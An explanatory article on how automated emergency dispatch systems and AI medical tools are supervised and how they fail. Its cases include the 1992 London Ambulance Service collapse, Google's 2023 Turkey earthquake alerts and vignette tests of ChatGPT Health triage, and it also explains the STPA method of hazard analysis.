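# Automated emergency systems and AI medical decisions: how they fail in a crisis and how to assure their safety

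## What automated emergency systems do and who supervises them

Automated emergency systems are computer programs that do part of the work of responding to emergencies. Ambulance, fire and police services use them to sort calls and send vehicles, and hospitals use them to rank patients, watch vital signs and write records. People also consult chatbots at home before deciding whether to seek care. Some of these programs follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others, which people usually mean by "AI", learned from large collections of speech, text or patient data. Much of what they do is triage, the sorting of patients or callers by how urgently they need help.

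The programs differ most in how much they may do before a person steps in. Some only record what happened, and staff make every decision. Others advise, proposing a decision and waiting for someone to accept it; this is usually called decision support. Others make decisions that take effect unless someone objects. Some act alone and finish the task with no one watching, though a person may check a sample afterwards. How much a program may do is separate from whether anyone really supervises it. Human oversight means a person's real ability to notice, question and stop what a system does, in time to matter. A dispatcher who has the right to overrule a suggestion but only four seconds to consider it can exercise very little oversight.

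### From the call to the ward

When someone calls 911, the American emergency number, a person usually still answers. *Governing AI in emergency communications*, by the California police chief Christopher Ramos, describes a model that has hardly changed since the 1980s, in which that person types the details into a computer-aided dispatch system, sets the priority and sends help. Computer-aided dispatch software records emergency calls, tracks vehicles, and proposes or makes assignments. Its role is advisory if it lists the nearest free ambulance for a dispatcher to confirm. If it assigns the ambulance itself, its decision stands unless the dispatcher cancels it.

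So far, AI has been added around this core. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, described it as a decision-support tool that centers were gradually adopting. NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, lists its uses as call triage, transcription, translation and handling non-emergency calls. Transcription only records what is said. Translation can directly affect the decision, because a dispatcher who does not speak the daughter's language cannot catch a mistranslated word before acting on it.

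Seattle's fire department has used software from the company Corti on medical 911 calls since 2023, and did so for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). The software listens to calls and suggests which callers could be sent to a nurse line in Texas instead of getting a rapid response, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a partly machine-written summary of local reporting. City officials say dispatchers make the final decision. How well this protects patients depends on how prone dispatchers are to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives no alert, despite contrary evidence one has or could easily get. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments with doctors. The University of Washington's medical system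 is evaluating the Seattle software but has shared no results.

Software already acts alone on non-emergency lines. Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that an AI agent nicknamed Lezle took close to 5,000 calls in about two months in Craighead County, Arkansas, and handled more than half of them without a dispatcher. Many callers wanted records or asked about warrants. A dispatcher there said that words such as "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" can send the caller straight to a human. Early on, the agent told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, but the county sends an officer to every crash.

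That error seems at odds with an assurance from Intrado (2026), a company that sells 911 technology, that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources, close an incident or make any other real-world decision without explicit human authorization. Lezle could not send an officer, but it could in effect prevent one from being sent. If the daughter had called the non-emergency number and said that her father had fallen and would not wake up, she would have used none of the three words the dispatcher mentioned, and her father's chances would have depended on what else the system is set up to detect.

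An automated external defibrillator reads the heart's rhythm and determines whether a shock could help. On most models, a person then presses a button to deliver the shock, while fully automatic models deliver it themselves after a warning. Such software has acted alone in life-or-death situations for years, answering one narrow question from a clear electrical signal.

At the hospital a triage nurse decides how long the man can wait. Software may advise the nurse by proposing an urgency level or flagging a dangerous pattern in his record. On the ward a bedside monitor measures his pulse and oxygen and sounds an alarm when a value crosses a limit. The alarm is also only advice, but a nurse with several patients will also take the lack of an alarm as a sign that his values are within their limits. In treatment, AI mostly does paperwork, drafting the notes, the bill and the insurer's authorization.

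For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 about how autonomous clinical AI is. They concluded that fully autonomous AI did not exist in clinical settings. One interviewee called current systems "0% autonomous". Another described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which are implants that treat movement disorders and other conditions. The assistant cuts a clinician's work from fifteen minutes to five per patient, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. The group considered autonomous diagnosis and real-time intervention in acute care out of reach, partly because the software fabricates information and gives inconsistent answers, and partly because the doctor remains liable whatever the software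 recommends. One participant said a moderate error rate may be tolerable in a family doctor's office, where the next visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room, where many decisions are irreversible.

The study interviewed twenty people, some of them students and some recruited through one another, so it cannot establish that no autonomous system exists anywhere. The interviews also ended before Utah allowed software to write first-time prescriptions. The study is more convincing about why hospitals hold back from using autonomous systems, because people who build the systems and people who use them gave much the same reasons.

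### A thousand callers

An example with invented figures illustrates the terms used for errors. Of 1,000 callers, 10 have a real emergency, and a program rates each call as urgent or not urgent.

| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Rated not urgent | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The program catches 9 of the 10 emergencies, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 90 percent. It rates 891 of the 990 other callers as not urgent, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it rates as not urgent, is also 90 percent. The missed emergency is under-triage, because the program rated it as less urgent than it was, and the 99 false alarms are over-triage. Only 9 of the 108 calls rated urgent are real emergencies, so the positive predictive value is about 8 percent. It is low even though the program is fairly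 good, because emergencies are rare among these callers.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that rated every caller "not urgent" would be right 99 percent of the time and miss all ten emergencies. Designers can also change the threshold for rating a call urgent. A more cautious setting might catch the tenth emergency but raise another hundred false alarms, and someone has to decide whether that is worth it.

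The table also shows which calls a supervisor has to check. A dispatcher who double-checks the 108 calls rated urgent will weed out false alarms but never find the missed emergency. To find it, someone must review the 892 calls the program rated as harmless, which would take almost 45 hours at three minutes a call. Software that picks out callers for a nurse line, as Seattle's does, makes its most dangerous mistakes among the calls it rates as harmless.

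### How far 911 centers have gone, and why

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on December 3 that 42 percent of US 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency-communications professionals. This figure includes both centers that rely on AI every day and centers that are still looking into it, so the share actually using AI is at most 42 percent. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. Intrado reports that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, but that figure comes from a seller and counts people rather than centers.

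The pressure to buy is easier to document. The National Emergency Number Association, the profession's main US body, expects centers to answer 90 percent of calls within 15 seconds. In early 2026 a reporter for Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom, requested five years of answering times from more than 100 centers in and around the largest cities. Of the 68 that had sent records, nearly half missed the standard in 2025. Los Angeles police answered 64 percent of 2.9 million calls in time, and Kansas City, Missouri, answered 56 percent. In 18 cities alone, more than 1.3 million callers waited at least 40 seconds. The wait matters for the man on the kitchen floor because immediate resuscitation after a cardiac arrest can double or triple the chance of survival, and a dispatcher can talk his daughter through it only after picking up.

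Type Investigations found no single cause, but understaffing stood out. Two industry groups put the average vacancy rate at around 25 percent between 2019 and 2022. Many calls are about parking or noise, and in some areas more than 60 percent are not emergencies, according to Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers*. This makes automated systems that can take those calls appealing. NTIA credits AI tools with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40 percent at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36 percent on average in Monterey County, California.

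These figures measure workload, not how many callers the software wrongly turned away or whether the emergency line got faster. Changes in staffing can also help. Oakland, California, answered 42 percent of its emergency calls within 15 seconds in 2023 and 71 percent in 2025, which is still well short of the standard. Type Investigations attributes the improvement partly to changes in hiring and recruitment.

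### AI hospitals and prescriptions without a doctor

Most reports of AI-run hospitals go back to one project, Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital in Beijing. It began as a simulation, and in late 2024 it had 42 AI doctors in 21 departments and only simulated patients, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *This Hospital in Beijing to Introduce AI Doctors Next Year* (2024). The much-repeated figure of 93 percent diagnostic accuracy, which appears in *AI Agent Doctors Score 93% in Diagnostics at China's Virtual Hospital*, comes from medical exam datasets. Such tests often use vignettes, which are short written patient cases in which the relevant facts have already been gathered.

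The university later extended the project to real patients, launching it as a working service in April 2025 to assist doctors in four fields, starting at one partner hospital and its online branch (TechNode, *Tsinghua University launches AI-driven hospital to train next-gen doctors*, 2025). China Daily (2025) reported that it was writing medical records, sending follow-up reminders and releasing appointment slots. By February 2026 it was in extended trials at six Beijing hospitals. *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* (Wei, 2026) describes an 80-year-old woman who types in her symptoms at home, uploads old prescriptions and receives a preliminary assessment before her visit. In terms of the levels above, the system records and advises.

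The term "AI hospital" has spread faster than the practice. In March 2026 China announced its first "super AI hospital", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Global Times (2026) described various kinds of AI hospital "emerging one after another" and reported on a new consensus document that its organizers called the first internationally recognized definition. Tsinghua University's *An International Definition for AI Hospitals Released* (2026) shows that the university co-hosted the forum that issued the document. For now, an "AI hospital" is an ordinary hospital, or an online service attached to one, in which software prepares the visit and the paperwork and doctors treat the patient.

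In Utah, software has come closer to acting alone. The state signs agreements with companies to suspend enforcement of particular state rules for a limited time. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

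The first company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. This system, too, therefore only advises. In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests, and in six or seven of those the first reviewing doctor wanted more information. It held back the other 28, and reviewers thought it overly cautious in about nine. A co-founder said that the company could tune the system to approve more. As with the threshold in the table of callers, that would reduce needless referrals but risk more wrong renewals.

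Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgments, and the state has since started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the program only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension, but the state kept it going.

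A second company, Nolla Health, began on October 5, 2026 to issue first-time prescriptions. Its app scores acne from photographs of the face and picks from eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 the software sends them itself and a physician looks at them weekly. After that a physician checks at least 10 percent once a month. So the software starts by advising and could end by acting alone for nine patients in ten. To advance, it must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss no case that calls for an immediate stop, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains. (The law firm counts two reviewing physicians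 in the first phase, HealthDay one.)

Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) surveys other states' rules and finds that those states also expect licensed humans to stay accountable. Accountability after the fact is useful, but it does not ensure that anyone can stop a wrong prescription in time.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists emergency care, acute care and unstable patients among the uses that the pilots have so far not covered, because the office is more reluctant to test a tool when its possible mistakes are more serious and harder to reverse. A company that wanted to move from acne to chest pain would therefore need an almost entirely new safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place.

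### Why a crisis is a special test

Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary days. In a storm or a major accident, calls surge and dispatchers can be overwhelmed, as Police1 notes, and the mix of calls also changes. If the program from the table handled 3,000 callers, 150 of them with real emergencies, it would miss 15 people instead of one at the same sensitivity of 90 percent. Its sensitivity may also fall, because smoke inhalation, a new infection or a crowd of people shouting into phones may be unlike anything in its training data. At 80 percent, it would miss 30. One of the researchers whom Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed complained that public test datasets leave out the outliers, and called the results in real practice "a disaster". Tsinghua's developers try to address this by training on synthetic patients in crises that no hospital could stage, but this training can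 cover only what the simulation contains.

Supervision also weakens at this point. Reviewing the calls the program rated harmless took 45 hours on the ordinary day, and now there are about three times as many such calls, with the same number of dispatchers or fewer. The networks may fail too. A 2025 survey by the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) and Carbyne, which sells 911 software, reported surging outages and unprecedented burnout (NENA, *ICYMI*, 2025). A center then needs a fallback, a way of working when the automated system is off or staff cannot trust it, but staff who have let software take the routine calls for two years may be out of practice.

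How a system should respond to a failure depends on its job. A prescription app can be fail-safe, meaning that it stops in a harmless state. It hands the request to a doctor, and the patient usually loses a day. Emergency dispatch has no harmless state to stop in, because callers still need urgent help. It has to be fail-operational, meaning that calls still get answered and ambulances still go out while part of the system is down.

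## Working out how the system could fail

People who build or approve a fail-operational system need to know beforehand how it could fail. Two well-documented failures, at the London Ambulance Service in 1992 and in Google's earthquake alerts in 2023, did not depend on any single part breaking down. Listing each system's parts and asking what happens when each one breaks would probably have missed them.

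### London, October 1992

The London Ambulance Service was then the largest in the world and took between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. In its control room, a call-taker wrote the details on a paper form, a conveyor belt carried the form to a collection point, and an allocator chose an ambulance. Management was under heavy pressure to speed this up and ordered software to automate nearly all of the work. Crews would press buttons on a terminal in the vehicle to report their status, a tracking system would report their position, and the software would propose the nearest free ambulance. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call-taker could send it without involving an allocator.

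This design needed near-perfect information about every vehicle's location and status, according to the official inquiry, South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The information was often poor. Crews sometimes failed to press a button while dealing with a patient, or gave up after repeated transmission failures. The radio system had black spots, and it jammed at shift changes, when many crews logged on at once. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one the software had assigned. Until October 1992, an error in a formula hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

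For most of that year, staff coped because they could correct the screen when it was wrong. They used the software alongside printed forms, and in each of three divisions an allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. At 7 a.m. on Monday, October 26, the service stopped using the paper forms, rearranged the control room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, began running all of London as one area and allowed only the assignments that the software proposed. These changes weakened human oversight. The inquiry found no relevant change to the software itself in the preceding weeks.

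The trouble then built up as follows:

1. Early in the morning there were few calls, and staff could still deal with wrong positions and statuses. As calls increased, so did the errors, and the new layout made them harder to spot.
2. The software had correct data on fewer and fewer vehicles. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent a distant one when a closer one was free.
3. When a crew's status did not change as expected, the software produced an exception message for staff to sort out. It also put calls that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list. Exception messages that nobody dealt with generated more of them.
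4. The growing lists slowed the computers, and entries scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff could overlook them. With fewer vehicles apparently free, the software searched farther away, which took more computing time. While an allocator was trying to reach a crew, nobody else could assign that vehicle.
5. Patients waited, and people called again to ask where the ambulance was. There were too few call-takers, and their screens were slow. The average time a call rang before anyone answered peaked at around ten minutes on October 26, so new emergencies had to wait along with the repeat calls.
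6. Crews grew frustrated with wrong assignments and with the public's anger at their late arrival. This may have made them less careful with the buttons and more inclined to take a different vehicle, which would have made the data worse still.

Two attempts to help probably did harm. At one point staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computers, which probably left more incidents without an ambulance. Staff also had instructions to use voice radio as little as possible. This let more data messages through, but crews and controllers could no longer sort out a wrong assignment by talking to each other.

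### How repeat calls multiply

A calculation with invented figures shows why such a loop can grow out of control. Suppose that 1,000 people call about new incidents and that each call leads to an average of *r* repeat calls. The total number of calls is 1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which equals 1,000 / (1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.1, the center receives about 1,111 calls. If *r* is 0.5, it receives 2,000, and if *r* is 0.8, it receives 5,000.

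A center with enough staff for 1,500 calls can therefore cope until *r* reaches one third. Beyond that point the queue grows, callers wait longer and more of them ring again, so *r* rises further. A small increase in delay can make such a center collapse even if no more people need help.

Something close to this happened in London, where the surge in calls came mostly from the ambulance service's own delays. The inquiry found that on both October 26 and 27 ambulances carried fewer emergency patients than the daily average for October, although management had suggested that those days were unusually busy. Adjusted for the extra repeat calls, the number of calls was only 6 percent above average.

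The inquiry also concluded that the computer system did not fail in a technical sense on those two days. It was sometimes unacceptably slow, but overall it did what its designers had intended, and the design itself had fatal flaws. The software also went live with 81 known problems outstanding, of which the service graded two as severe degradation and 44 as poorer service to patients. Still, the inquiry team believed that most wrong assignments came from bad data about vehicles, and only some from errors in the part of the program that chose vehicles.

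### The crash of November 4 and the death toll

On the afternoon of October 27 the control room went back to its half-manual method, which worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on November 4 the system slowed down and then froze, and restarting the workstations did not help. About three weeks earlier a programmer had accidentally left in a piece of code that used a little of the server's memory every time the system sent a vehicle and never released it, so the server eventually ran out.

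A standby server should have taken over, but the supplier had set it up for the paperless system. London was now using a version with printers, and nobody had tested the switch to the standby server with that version. Staff listened to the call recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, then worked entirely on paper. The failure caused little disruption because it happened at a quiet hour. It was a failure in the everyday sense, in which a part stops working and the backup does not start. London's dispatch software went down again in 2017.

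Many accounts give a death toll for the 1992 failure. The security researcher Ross Anderson wrote that it was "believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives" (Anderson (1998), in *Safety failure*). Press reports and a trade union had made similar claims at the time. The inquiry replied that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for any death. Hansard (1993) records that Lord Desai, citing a newspaper, told the House of Lords on February 25, 1993, that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, but giving evidence at an inquest does not mean the service was found responsible.

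The inquiry's statement covers only cases that coroners had considered by February 1993. It can also be hard to prove that a delay killed someone who was already gravely ill. Patients certainly waited far too long, but nobody has established how many suffered lasting harm, so the figure of 20 deaths should not be presented as fact.

### Turkey, February 2023

Google's earthquake alert system uses people's phones as sensors and has no control room. A phone lying still can detect the first, faster waves of an earthquake, which do little damage, and signal Google's servers. The servers combine signals from many phones, estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, and alert people before the slower, destructive waves reach them. In 2023 there were two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" was an ordinary notification for light shaking. "Take Action", for stronger shaking, filled the screen and sounded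 a loud alarm even if the phone was set to Do Not Disturb. The estimated magnitude largely determines who gets which alert. Stogaitis (2025), a Google engineer, explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that a low estimate can leave people in danger without a warning, a high one causes false alarms, and taking longer to improve the estimate leaves people less warning time.

At 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southeastern Turkey. Together with a second large earthquake later that day, it killed more than 55,000 people. Google sent only 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake, although ten million people within 98 miles of the epicenter could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Google's system under-triaged the earthquake, and about half a million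 people received a weaker alert that would not have woken someone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb.

Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had performed well, but more than two years after the earthquake its researchers described the failure in *Science*. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that the first estimate, 7.1 seconds after the earthquake began, was magnitude 4.5, and that the estimate never rose above 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so even the highest estimate understated the earthquake's energy by a factor of more than 20,000.

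The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists the three causes that Google gave for the failure. The first was that the software looked at too short a stretch of data, which Neowin puts at 10 seconds. Mostafa Mousavi, who helped to build the system, tells Simon (2026) in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* that a large earthquake takes time to develop, and that its final magnitude is hard to estimate while the fault is still rupturing. The second cause was that too many phones supplied unreliable data, for example because someone had moved or dropped them. The third was another feedback loop, in which the weaker alerts made phones vibrate and so disturbed the motion sensors that the system relied on.

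Google has since extended the window to 30 seconds, become more selective about which phones it uses and stopped the weaker alert from vibrating. When its researchers reran the first earthquake with the new software, the magnitude estimate started at 4.6 and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds, and 10 million phones would have received the strongest alert. Rerunning the earthquake that prompted the changes is a weak test, because the engineers already know the right answer. Later earthquakes are better evidence, and their results are mixed.

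In April 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 6.2 struck near Istanbul. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, a paper written mostly by Google staff, Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) estimate that 90 percent of the people in the shaken area could have received a correct alert in time, but that figure is for the weaker alert. About 8 million people experienced shaking strong enough for the stronger alert, Take Action. It could reach only about 117,000 of them, and it would have come 7 to 18 seconds after the strong shaking arrived. The system's highest magnitude estimate was 6.04, so an error of less than 0.2 was enough to make the alert area much too small. The earthquake struck at midday, and most of the 8 million had already received the weaker alert. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that at night the weaker alert would largely have failed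 to wake them.

Two much larger earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, hit Venezuela 39 seconds apart in June 2026. This time the system sent nearly 1.4 million of its strongest alerts, and alerts of all kinds reached 11.4 million people, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). So the system can now recognize a very large earthquake early enough to send the strongest alert widely. To work out its sensitivity, we would also need to know how many people should have received that alert.

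### A method for finding such failures in advance

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method of looking for hazards by studying how a system is controlled. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the view that many accidents happen because nobody kept a process within safe limits, even though every part worked as intended.

The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. In dispatch, the loss might be a patient dying or suffering lasting harm for lack of timely care. The dangerous condition, which engineers call a hazard, is that someone with an emergency has no suitable ambulance on the way. The definition leaves out computers because the hazard can arise even when all of them are running.

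Next, they draw the control loop. A controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is its current picture of the situation. For London the simplest version looks like this:

```
                  "send an ambulance"
  DISPATCH SOFTWARE ------------------> CREW AND VEHICLE
  (list of vehicle                              |
   positions and                                |
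   statuses)                                    |
          ^                                     |
          |      position signals and           |
          +------- status buttons <-------------+
```

The software's process model was its list of vehicles. A fuller diagram would add the allocators, who receive exception messages and can correct the list, and the public, who make the calls. It would also show repeat calls as an arrow from waiting patients back to the telephone lines.

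In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be dangerous for it to be missing, wrong, mistimed, or stopped too soon or too late. The table does this for "send an ambulance". It also describes what happened in London and gives a rule that a designer might adopt for each case.

| The command is | What happened in London | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Calls scrolled off the screen, and some had no ambulance | A call stays visible until someone closes it |
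| Wrong | Several ambulances went to one incident, or a distant one went instead of a closer one | The screen shows how old each position is, and staff can overrule the proposal |
| Mistimed | Assignments took longer as the lists grew and the software searched farther away | An alarm sounds if a call has no ambulance after a set time |
| Stopped too soon | One allocator reportedly assigned vehicles without sending them | The call stays open until the crew confirms that it is on its way |

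The fourth step is to work out how each of these could happen. The controller's picture of the situation may be wrong, as when a crew has not pressed a button. The picture may be right but the decision rule faulty. London's software sometimes failed to choose the nearest vehicle because of programming errors. A correct command may also get lost on the radio, or the crew may receive it and take a different vehicle. Tracing each cause around the drawing shows its effects. A missed button press leads to a wrong assignment, then to a delay, and then to another call, which the drawing shows as an arrow from the patient to the telephone.

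The analysts can also use this to decide what to test. They could replay an ordinary day's calls with a growing share of late button presses and false positions, have staff work in the real room layout, and find the point at which the queue stops shrinking. The inquiry said it should have been possible to build such errors into an automated test, and found no evidence that anyone had done so.

### What a list of faults would miss

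The older method, failure mode and effects analysis, goes through a system part by part and records how each part could fail, what would follow and how serious that would be. It is well suited to the crash of November 4. An analyst could have listed "server stops" without foreseeing the programmer's mistake, and would then have asked what takes over when the server stops and whether anyone has tried it.

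For October 26 the list would have been much less useful. One line might have been "vehicle position missing", with the effect "a slightly more distant ambulance goes". Another might have been "crew forgets a button", with the effect "a controller corrects the status". Each seems tolerable on its own, and the inquiry thought the individual imperfections might not have been serious. But a controller needs time and information to correct the status, and the service had just made both much harder to get. The list would also have had no line for the loop, because it is not located in any one part, or for the decision to stop using paper forms, because that is not a fault in a component.

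The Turkish failure also shows the difference. On a list of parts, a phone that vibrates when an alert arrives and a motion sensor that registers the vibration are both working properly. An analyst who draws an arrow from the alert to the phone, and another from the phone back to the server, is more likely to notice that the two interfere. The question about stopping too soon leads to the 10-second window, because the software stopped revising its estimate while the earthquake was still growing. The question about wrong commands also matters, because an alarming message that nobody needed might well cause injuries. Mousavi and colleagues report that at least 359 people were injured in Istanbul in April 2025, most of them through panic rather than damage to buildings, but they could not determine how alerts affect panic.

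The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because a careful team could add crew mistakes and repeat calls to its list of faults. A careless team using STPA could also leave the callers out of the control loop. STPA does not estimate how likely each failure is, so a team with limited time still has to judge which ones to deal with first. The London case shows how the method works, but it cannot prove that people using it in 1992 would have found the problem, because the table is easy to fill in when one knows what happened.

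They might also have found it without anyone acting on it. Unsuccessful bidders for the London contract had questioned whether the radio system could carry the load. In March 1992 the service's systems manager called for a test of the communications at full volume. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry found no evidence that anyone acted on either warning. The analysis therefore needs an owner with the power to delay the launch, and its results belong in the safety case.

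The four questions work equally well for newer software, such as Seattle's nurse-line program. If the command "send this caller to the nurse line" is missing, an ambulance may go to someone who did not need it. If the command is given wrongly, a person having a heart attack waits for a nurse. The command comes too early if the caller has not yet mentioned chest pain, and the transfer ends too soon if the line drops and neither the dispatcher nor the nurse is still handling the case. In London, staff could compare the software's list of vehicles with the vehicles themselves. A program that learned from recorded calls has no similar list showing its assessment of the caller's condition, so the analysis can show which of its mistakes would be dangerous, but tests are needed to show how often it makes them.

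## Testing the system's decisions on written cases

Researchers usually measure how often a program misjudges urgency by giving it written cases and comparing its answers with those of doctors. This puts no patient at risk, and researchers don't have to wait for rare emergencies. They can also change a single detail and see whether the answer changes. But the result depends on how they write the cases, decide the correct answers and score the replies. All three affect the most widely discussed result so far, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies.

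### How researchers build a vignette test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They had written 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 scenarios across 21 fields of medicine. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs.

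Three physicians then independently placed each vignette on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They worked from published guidelines and agreed closely. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the rest were "edge cases" for which either of two neighboring levels was reasonable.

The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants covered every combination of four details. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. The message did or did not include a misleading remark from someone else, such as a friend who thought it was nothing serious, and the patient did or did not have trouble getting to care. Since everything else in the case stayed the same, the researchers could trace a changed answer to the detail they switched.

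To make scoring simple, the prompt told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use, but someone has to decide what level of urgency the advice implies. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, had two respiratory physicians decide this without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. The physicians scored only the advice that applied to the symptoms the patient had mentioned.

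The definition of under-triage can also change the measured rate. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates between 2 and 17.2 percent. The lowest rate may be partly due to that study's stricter definition, which counted only errors that could cause harm.

A system's score also depends on the mix of cases. Six language models averaged 89 percent accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 vignettes described patients who needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent. A German project, *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, builds its vignettes from the records of the national medical on-call service, so that the cases resemble those of the people who use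 it. Such vignettes still leave out people who never contact the service and any details its software does not record.

### What the 52 percent rests on

ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale. On vignettes with one correct level, it chose that level in 93 percent of responses when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and in 77 percent when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. When the patient could stay at home, it was right in only 35 percent of responses. In most of the rest it advised a scheduled appointment, and it sent none of these patients to the emergency department. In emergencies, it was right in 31 of 64 responses and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other 33 (52 percent).

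Those 64 responses came from four vignettes about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. In a supplementary test, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 16 | 13 |
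| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Including the textbook emergencies, which add no misses, lowers the rate from 52 percent to 17 percent (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the conditions were not chosen to represent the emergencies people bring to it.

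The explanations given with the answers are more informative. In the asthma case, one response mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetes case, responses described the condition as early or mild and treated normal potassium as reassuring. All five diabetes misses came from the version with blood tests, so more information did not always help. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is likely to progress. The answers are consistent with this explanation, but two conditions are not much evidence for it.

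### Misleading remarks and a missing crisis banner

Of the four details, only the misleading remark had a statistically significant effect, and only in the edge cases. The recommended level shifted in 32 of 240 responses with the remark, against 8 of 240 without it. Of these 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care, perhaps because some remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance. Of the 32 responses that shifted with the remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. Still, a relative who plays down the symptoms can change the recommendation in a borderline case, and relatives often speak for the patient in an emergency.

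The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule one out. Its data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

The researchers also checked a safeguard, a banner reading "Help is available" that links to the American suicide and crisis line. They wrote 14 vignettes about people with suicidal thoughts and ran each in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only 4 of the vignettes and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only his symptoms and never when the message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a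 method than for patients who had.

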